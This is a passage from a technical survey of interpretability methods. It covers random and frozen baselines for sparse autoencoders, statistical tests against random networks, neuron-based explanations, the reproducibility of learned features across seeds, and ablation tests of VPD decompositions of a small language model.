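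| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No control matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but reconstructs far worse and does badly at causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on causal editing but falls well behind when the probe can use five latents.

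Korznikov and colleagues trained three SAEs of each kind and tested whether the fully trained ones scored higher than the controls. They made 30 comparisons for each measure, covering all layers, two SAE architectures and two ways of drawing the random numbers. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for causal editing. With only three SAEs of each kind, the test can easily miss a real difference, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the controls are equally good.

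Causal editing can barely separate good SAEs from bad ones at layer 19 or in Llama. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51 at layer 19 and 0.53 in Llama. One frozen decoder in Llama had an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing. Layer 12 is more informative, and there the trained SAEs significantly beat every control except the soft-frozen decoder.

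### How much the controls can still learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds strict, but it lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. At that limit, a latent's direction d of length 1 is

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random start and u is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can overlap by 0.6 with almost any feature, which is roughly 30 times as much.

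Latents can also combine to match a direction u more closely than any of them does alone. If ten latents share the same u and are equally active, their learned parts add up to a length of 6. Their random parts add up to only about 2.5 because they point in different directions, so the total has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with u.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent in a soft-frozen SAE could align with a given feature while staying within the permitted angle of its starting direction. They conclude that the SAE must work by making "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. The calculation shows that almost no latent can point exactly along a feature, but a latent can be useful without exact alignment, and a learned part of length 0.6 is not vanishingly small.

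They also tried stricter limits on the angle. The table compares these results with those of a frozen decoder whose directions were also drawn uniformly from all directions. The frozen decoder in the earlier table instead used random directions that followed the spread of the model's real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
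|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and causal editing scores change little between limits of 0.8 and 0.95. But the frozen row suggests that causal editing still depends on learned directions, as explained variance does. A learned part of at most 0.31 is enough to raise the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, so most of the gain in both comes from the first small amount of learning.

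Limiting the decoder hardly changes the probing results, probably because the encoder is still trained. Chanin's shuffled dictionary showed that the probing and interpretability tests depend only on when latents are active. A frozen decoder affects these tests only indirectly, because training makes a latent active when its fixed direction happens to be useful.

The frozen encoder is the better control for these two tests. Its latents were much less interpretable, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder still scored 0.64 on probing, which may be partly because the test uses labels to pick one latent out of 73,728, and a few of those will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The causal editing test, RAVEL, also trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so some learning happens in the test itself.

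The experiments therefore don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, but they do support the narrower conclusion that a high score on causal editing doesn't show that an SAE's latents point along the network's features. Soft-frozen SAEs do as well as trained ones on that test, even though a soft-frozen latent can't have a cosine similarity much above 0.6 with most features, and a match on the synthetic data required 0.8.

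Ordinary SAEs may have the same weakness. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE without any limit, its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. The explained variance at the end of training was 0.86.

They recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE and comparing the SAE with the controls on each measure separately. They haven't tried the controls on transcoders. For parameter decomposition, a similar control could fix each subcomponent's reading direction at random. Random directions are almost never perpendicular to an activation, so nearly every subcomponent would probably count as important, and the control would be recognizable by its high L0. If so, a low L0 would be stronger evidence in parameter decomposition than in an SAE.

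### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put the randomness in the network instead. They trained SAEs in full on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- The trained model.
- The same model before any training.
- A model whose weights are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, matrix by matrix.
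- The same random model, but with the trained embeddings of the input tokens.
- A noise control, which has the trained weights but gives every token a new random embedding each time it occurs.

The interpretability test resembled the one for the frozen SAEs. A language model read a description of a latent and judged whether the tokens marked in a text fit the description. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the trained and random versions got similar scores, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than the noise control was, both in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions.

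The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

The noise control helps to explain these results. It keeps everything the model learned except the link between a token and its embedding, and the interpretability score collapses. The random networks have learned nothing, but the word "cat" enters them as the same vector every time, and the score stays high. Because the vector is always the same, an SAE can devote a latent to "cat" that is easy to describe, and the description predicts the latent's activity very well.

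Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A latent's entropy, calculated from the texts that activate it most strongly, is 0 if it responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and didn't rise in this way.

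The noise control had the highest entropy, but its latents respond to many tokens with no pattern that anyone can describe, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. Only the trained model has later layers that combine high entropy with high interpretability.

#### Why a random network looks sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the good scores on random networks. One is that the input already contains features in superposition, and random layers preserve it. Suppose the embeddings are x = Dz, where z is a list of feature amounts, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

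Wx = (WD)z

The amounts are the same and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still look for a sparse code.

The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser, or at least easier to write as a sparse sum. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely when the inputs had no sparse structure as when they had planted features. Real word vectors also became easier to encode after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues conclude that these toy experiments support both explanations, but they leave open which one matters more in transformers.

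In either case, the SAE may describe the random network correctly, since token identity is present in its activations. But the scores are not evidence that the latents reflect something the network learned. Heap and colleagues state that they don't claim SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Statistical tests against a random network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose turning such comparisons into formal statistical tests. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

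Méloux and colleagues reproduced the mistake on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They ran 300 film reviews through it and checked whether the activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment, one layer and one principal component at a time. (Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.) Several correlations had a p-value below 0.05. If one tests 12 layers with 50 components each, about 30 of the 600 correlations will fall below that threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by 600, a standard correction, should remove nearly all of them.

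They also trained a simple classifier on the same random activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers preserve some information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" reveal its sentiment. The classifier's accuracy is therefore real, and correcting for repeated tests would not remove it, but it isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

The proposed test therefore compares a score with its value on random networks instead of with chance. The researcher calculates a score T on the trained network, then repeats the whole analysis on B random versions to get T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

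p = (1 + number of T_b that are at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. When Méloux and colleagues applied the test to classifiers like the one above, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

They say the test takes little compute, which is true for methods that need no training. But testing an SAE means training a new one on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so 20 would take about 240 hours for a single layer. With only three random networks, the p-value can't fall below 0.25.

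A fully random network is also a crude comparison, and Méloux and colleagues list several alternatives. Each suits a different claim:

- Random weights in one block of layers test whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Shuffled labels test whether a classifier could have found a pattern in anything.
- A partly trained model tests whether the result appears only once the model has learned the task.
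- A random rotation of the activations tests whether the original coordinates matter. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so an SAE should do equally well afterwards, whereas a claim about individual neurons should fail.

Beating a random network is still a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit a trained network equally well, and all of them may beat the random version. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in a network that used the Pizza algorithm, and it would presumably do far worse on random weights. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report every explanation the evidence allows, along with its uncertainty, instead of picking one. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

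### The network's own neurons

A learned decomposition should also outperform the network's own neurons. Neurons need no extra training and can't be a lookup table invented by the decomposition method, and ablating one removes a real step of the computation. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues accepted that one could describe a network accurately neuron by neuron, but objected that the description would be too long and that single neurons mix several mechanisms.

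Research in 2026 has challenged both of Braun and colleagues' objections, but in 2023 the case against neurons looked strong. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

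#### Whether neurons mix unrelated jobs

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures come from a neuron gradually extending its job during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original sequence.

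These numbers depend on how one defines a single job and how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the 90% shouldn't be taken as a precise score. As with SAE latents, the share of interpretable neurons also needs to be compared with the share of random directions that the same raters find interpretable when judging them in the same way.

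Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, so it has a single job when judged by its output. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

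*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studies AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and finds that principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons do. Cammarata attributes the unreadable late layers of another early image network to faults in its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons become easy to interpret once ordinary improvements fix those faults. If he is right, results from old architectures may not carry over to new ones.

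#### How many neurons an explanation needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE latents, and used the neurons directly to trace circuits. Their finding removes one of the main reasons for training a dictionary.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each layer's neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, increased the model's loss by just 2.9%.

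Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. A language model given the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, so a rough idea of the topic may often have been enough. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. The simulated values undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only the damage that such a replacement could undo. They accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

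The share of active neurons depends partly on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many per token. A neuron-by-neuron account of one prediction therefore gets longer as these models grow, even though it covers a smaller share of the network.

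Shone and Dunlap's results on facts support the same conclusion. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent related concepts, so a researcher can interpret them individually, but no single neuron is dedicated to the fact itself. A learned decomposition could help by representing the fact with one component instead of many neurons. Braun and colleagues' example of a stored fact about the sky is this kind of mechanism.

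### What a learned decomposition has to beat

A researcher has to compare neurons and dictionary latents at the same drop in model performance. If keeping only the strongest neurons lowers performance by 2.9%, the dictionary should be limited to just enough latents to match that drop. The researcher can then compare the two description lengths using the formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues, L0 × (B + log₂ D).

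For one layer of the Qwen model, naming one of the 4,096 available neurons takes 12 bits. With 7 bits for each amount, the 320 neurons take 320 × 19 = 6,080 bits. Naming one latent in a dictionary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, or 24 with its amount, so the dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs at most 253 latents. This calculation favours the dictionary because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the latents themselves. Neurons don't need those extra bits, since their weights are already part of the network.

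The parts of a decomposition must be useful in practice as well as give a shorter description. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, SAE latents generally did no better than individual entries of the activations at locating a variable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and by what they contribute, without further training. These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

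Neurons also leave part of the network unexplained, because they exist only in MLP layers. Much of a transformer's computation happens in attention layers, which have no equally obvious list of parts. Parameter decomposition can split attention matrices too, so it could be worth using even if it did only as well as neurons in the MLP layers. If the two did tie there, neurons would be the better choice for those layers, because a researcher can use them without first showing that a second model describes the network correctly.

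## Whether the same components return with a new seed, size or dataset

A learned decomposition depends not only on the network but also on the seed that sets the decomposition's random starting weights, the number of components it may use, and the sample of data. Changing these leaves the network's own weights the same, so a component that is one of the network's mechanisms should change little. A component that appears in only one run may result from that run's starting weights.

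Some differences between runs are harmless. A small dictionary has to leave features out, so a larger one should contain new parts, but it should also keep the old ones. If the new data contain no French, no method can find the parts that handle it.

### Matching components between runs

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so researchers have to match latents across two runs before comparing them. They either match each latent to the most similar one in the other run, as in the MMCS, or pair the latents one to one, as in the matched cosine. They usually find the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm.

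In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They call a latent shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Chance can't produce similarities this high in such large spaces. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries in 512 dimensions. The rotation preserved the angles within that dictionary but destroyed any correspondence with the other, and no latent then had a match above 0.7. Still, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If a latent in one run is 45 degrees from its partner in a second run, and that partner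 is 45 degrees from its own partner in a third, the first and third latents can be perpendicular.

### How many latents return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama-3-8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

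Latents that appear in only one run can be easy to interpret. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87. The latent it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. Latents found in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but a latent with a good description may still not appear in another run.

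The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at a time, and rose with longer training. It also depended on the kind of SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. It matched only the decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, and called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

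| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the SAEs that reconstruct better are less stable, so a researcher who chooses by explained variance will tend to pick a less reproducible dictionary. Within TopK, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 also increased explained variance, from 0.862 to 0.902, but reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%.

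Lim and colleagues found a more extreme drop in Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With 64 latents active, 64% of the latents returned in both of the other runs, compared with 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256 active. Most latents in the 256-active runs hardly ever fired, but even among the others only about 16% returned. When half as many latents are active as there are dimensions, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations, so the data do little to determine which set training finds.

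The unstable latents in GPT-2 contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones were less active. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, and "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

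Repeat runs also detect a failure that automated interpretation misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high interpretability scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

#### A more hopeful view

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be consistent if researchers choose the right architecture and training. They report a matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model, calculated here between two learned dictionaries and ignoring sign. This doesn't contradict the lower counts above, because an average can hide a large minority of latents that don't return. If 70% of latents had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38, the average would be 0.80.

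The synthetic test compares agreement between runs with recovery of planted features. The data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the features with a matched cosine of 0.97, while ReLU SAEs reached 0.63. Random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 by a rough calculation, so the ReLU SAEs had learned very little. For both types of SAE, agreement between runs ended up close to the recovery score. A researcher could therefore have used agreement to tell the good dictionaries from the bad ones without knowing the planted features, at least when the SAE has the right number of latents and the right number active.

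Song and colleagues also give a theorem for when two runs must agree. Suppose two dictionaries of D entries both reconstruct the data exactly, using at most k entries per input, and that within each dictionary different combinations of k entries always give different activations. With suitable data, the dictionaries are then identical except for the order and scale of their entries. The theorem guarantees this for a well-chosen set of

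k × (number of ways to choose k entries from D)²

examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³. Fewer may be enough, but SAEs for language models also don't reconstruct exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

### More data after the scores have levelled off

If instability came from too little training data, more data should remove it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same criterion for a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B. A loss recovered of 1 means the language model predicts as well from the reconstructed activations as from the real ones, and 0 means it predicts as badly as when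 the activations are set to zero.

| Training tokens | Loss recovered (L0 about 80) | Same partner in both pairings | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | Reference | Reference |

Between 25 and 50 million tokens, the loss recovered stayed the same to three decimal places, but the share of matching latents rose by 12 percentage points. Other scores, such as sparse probing and automated interpretation, went up and down without a clear trend. ReLU SAEs again shared more latents, 47.3% at 50 million tokens. BatchTopK SAEs shared 18.2% on Qwen3-8B and 14.9% on Pythia-160M after the same number of tokens. A good functional score is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents would return.

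It is less clear from the experiment why agreement improves. Ghosh and colleagues say they fixed the number of training steps and used each activation only once. Both can't be true for different amounts of data if the batch sizes were equal, so the improvement could come from more training rather than more data. They also don't compare two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. If two such SAEs shared only 40% of their latents, 28.9% would already be close to the limit.

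Some of the agreement may come from the starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, such as 2,782. Each SAE has at least 16,384 latents, so this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers used the same seed for every SAE, so a study that matched latents across layers may have overestimated how well they correspond.

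Training longer doesn't remove all the instability between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on growing samples converge to the same features, but their proof assumes that all the best solutions have the same features and that training finds one of these solutions. Repeat runs are supposed to test whether those assumptions hold for real activations.

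### Giving the method more parts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes and finds that some latents in larger SAEs capture information that smaller ones missed, while others are variants of latents the smaller ones already had. The paper concludes that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to lead to one correct set of latents, and that the choice of size is subjective.

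Making a transcoder larger also adds few reproducible latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of a million latents, about 22,000, or roughly 2%, appeared with both seeds. Most of the reproducible latents in these experiments corresponded to the layer's own neurons, so a researcher could have found them without training a transcoder. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

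Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their VPD decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. The number in use, counting those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The earlier figure of about 10,000 uses a different cutoff.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested, about 4,000 and 32,000. One would expect this difference if VPD's any-subset requirement discourages splitting. Even the smallest VPD run had 19,456 subcomponents available, more than twice as many as it used, so the test doesn't show what happens when there are too few.

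To check whether the larger transcoders were splitting features or finding new ones, Bushnaq and colleagues compared output directions across sizes, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, which is good evidence of splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But VPD's subcomponents generally match poorly between runs, which could keep this figure low even if they were splitting. The constant number of subcomponents in use is therefore better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

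#### The same number but different parts

Two runs can use the same number of subcomponents without finding the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with different seeds and calculated the average similarity between each subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run.

| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
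| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

Ordinary transcoders thus do better on the seed test, while VPD does better on the capacity test. VPD agrees less across seeds partly because it is trained on the model's output, and transcoders trained that way also agree less. The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.7 in both directions have a similarity of only 0.49 as matrices.

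### Stable parts that are wrong

A component can return in every run and still explain nothing. For example, a component that copies the whole network returns with any seed, number of components or dataset, and its similarity to the copy from another run is exactly 1. Principal components also return on the same data, whether or not the network computes with them, because their calculation has no random start.

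A lookup table of a fixed dataset can have the same entries with every seed, so detecting it requires a new sample. Similarly, the latent that Olah's transcoder used for a repeated input should return as long as the repeated input stays in the data.

Feature absorption is harder to detect by repeating runs. The word "short" starts with S in every dataset, so merging the "short" and "starts with S" features also lowers the loss on a new sample of English text. Repeat runs reveal faults that depend on the random seed or the sample, but not those that lower the loss every time.

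Researchers can also make a method more stable by restricting it. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's reading and writing directions at 1, which improves both reconstruction and agreement between seeds. The seeds may agree more because the SAE finds more real features, or because the restriction leaves training fewer alternatives. Only a test with planted features could distinguish these explanations.

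### Real mechanisms that look unstable

A correct decomposition can also fail the seed test. Like the identity matrix, any mechanism of rank two can be cut into rank-one pieces in many ways:

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

If one run finds the pieces on the left and another finds those on the right, both have found the whole mechanism. But if the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, no piece from one run has a similarity above 0.5 with any piece from the other, even though the two sums have a similarity of 1.

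SAEs may have a related problem when several features lie in a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. Unstable latents in GPT-2 likewise occupied similar subspaces from run to run, but those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so even unrelated ones would overlap a good deal.

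Different choices of directions within the plane can't fully explain the low return rate in the synthetic result. Four latents spaced evenly around a plane would leave every direction in it within 45 degrees of a latent, close enough to count as a match. The low rate suggests that some runs had too few latents in the plane, or that the latents also pointed partly out of it.

For VPD, one can test this explanation by grouping the subcomponents before comparing runs. If the runs found the same mechanisms but split them differently, correct grouping should raise the similarity close to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.32 for grouped components, against 0.28 for single subcomponents, so either the grouping was wrong or the runs found different mechanisms. They are unsure how much weight to give these scores, because a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.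 They consider agreement between seeds desirable, but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

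## Ablation tests on decomposed language models

Researchers can test some consequences of mechanistic faithfulness without knowing the ground truth. In an ablation test, they remove the parts of a decomposition identified as unimportant for a given input and measure how much the network's output changes.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are outside the token embeddings, which they did not decompose. VPD ended up using 9,972 of its 38,912 subcomponents. About 205 are important at a typical position in the text, including 19 in the second layer and 92 in the last.

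### Switching off the unimportant parts

The table gives the model's average loss on new text with different subcomponents turned on. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better. All rows except the top one leave out Δ, the part of the real weights that the subcomponents don't account for.

| What is switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
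|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The "pretraining compute recovered" metric compares the masked network's loss with the original network's loss at earlier stages of training. A score of 27% means the original reached the masked network's loss after 27% of its training compute. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. For example, the last 18% of this network's training lowered its loss by only about 0.01.

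The 82% score is not evidence that VPD found the right parts, because when every subcomponent is on, the score depends only on their sum. Any other way of splitting the same sum would get the same score.

The remaining rows do test the split between important and unimportant parts. If the unimportant parts had no effect, removing them would leave the loss at 2.72. Removing all of them raises it to 2.94, and leaving them on at random strengths raises it to 2.84, so together they contribute to the predictions. The increase of 0.22 is 8% of the loss, but the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training.

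For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8 to 27% while replacing the attention and MLP weights in all four layers. But the models differ greatly in size, and the measure also depends on how efficiently each model used its training compute.

VPD trains with random masks but not with only the important parts on, which is partly why the scores for that case are informative. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if the training loss included that test, a decomposition could, like the lookup table, trivially get almost perfect reconstruction without capturing any more of the network's computation.

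### Searching for the worst masks

A harder test is to vary the strengths of the unimportant parts, searching for the combination that changes the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the change by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the network's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from their original values. They ran the search on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using one set of strengths for all of them.

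| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked network is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. Yet the search changed only Δ and parts that supposedly don't matter on those inputs.

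#### Six subcomponents or 150

An example shows what the search for bad masks can detect. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, once with the search and once without it.

Without the search, six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and others respond to "lost" and promote a pronoun. With everything else off, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's. The circuit is small and readable, and it also works on "The lady lost her crown". But when the search turns other subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005.

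With the search, the result has 150 subcomponents. The probability is 1.000 with all other subcomponents off, 0.999 under random masks and 0.443 under the worst masks found. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. They think all 150 probably play some role, since the optimisation would otherwise have removed them. That doesn't quite follow, because some of the 150 may have been kept only because they help under combinations of masks that never occur in the intact network.

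A different prompt gives more direct support for the search. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output subcomponents of the second attention layer at that position from the full network lowers this to 0.015. When the same subcomponents are removed from the circuit for this prompt, the probability stays near 1.000 if all the unimportant parts are off, but falls to 0.021 under the worst masks. The search therefore detects an effect that also appears in the full network and that the simpler ablation test misses.

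### How much robustness to demand

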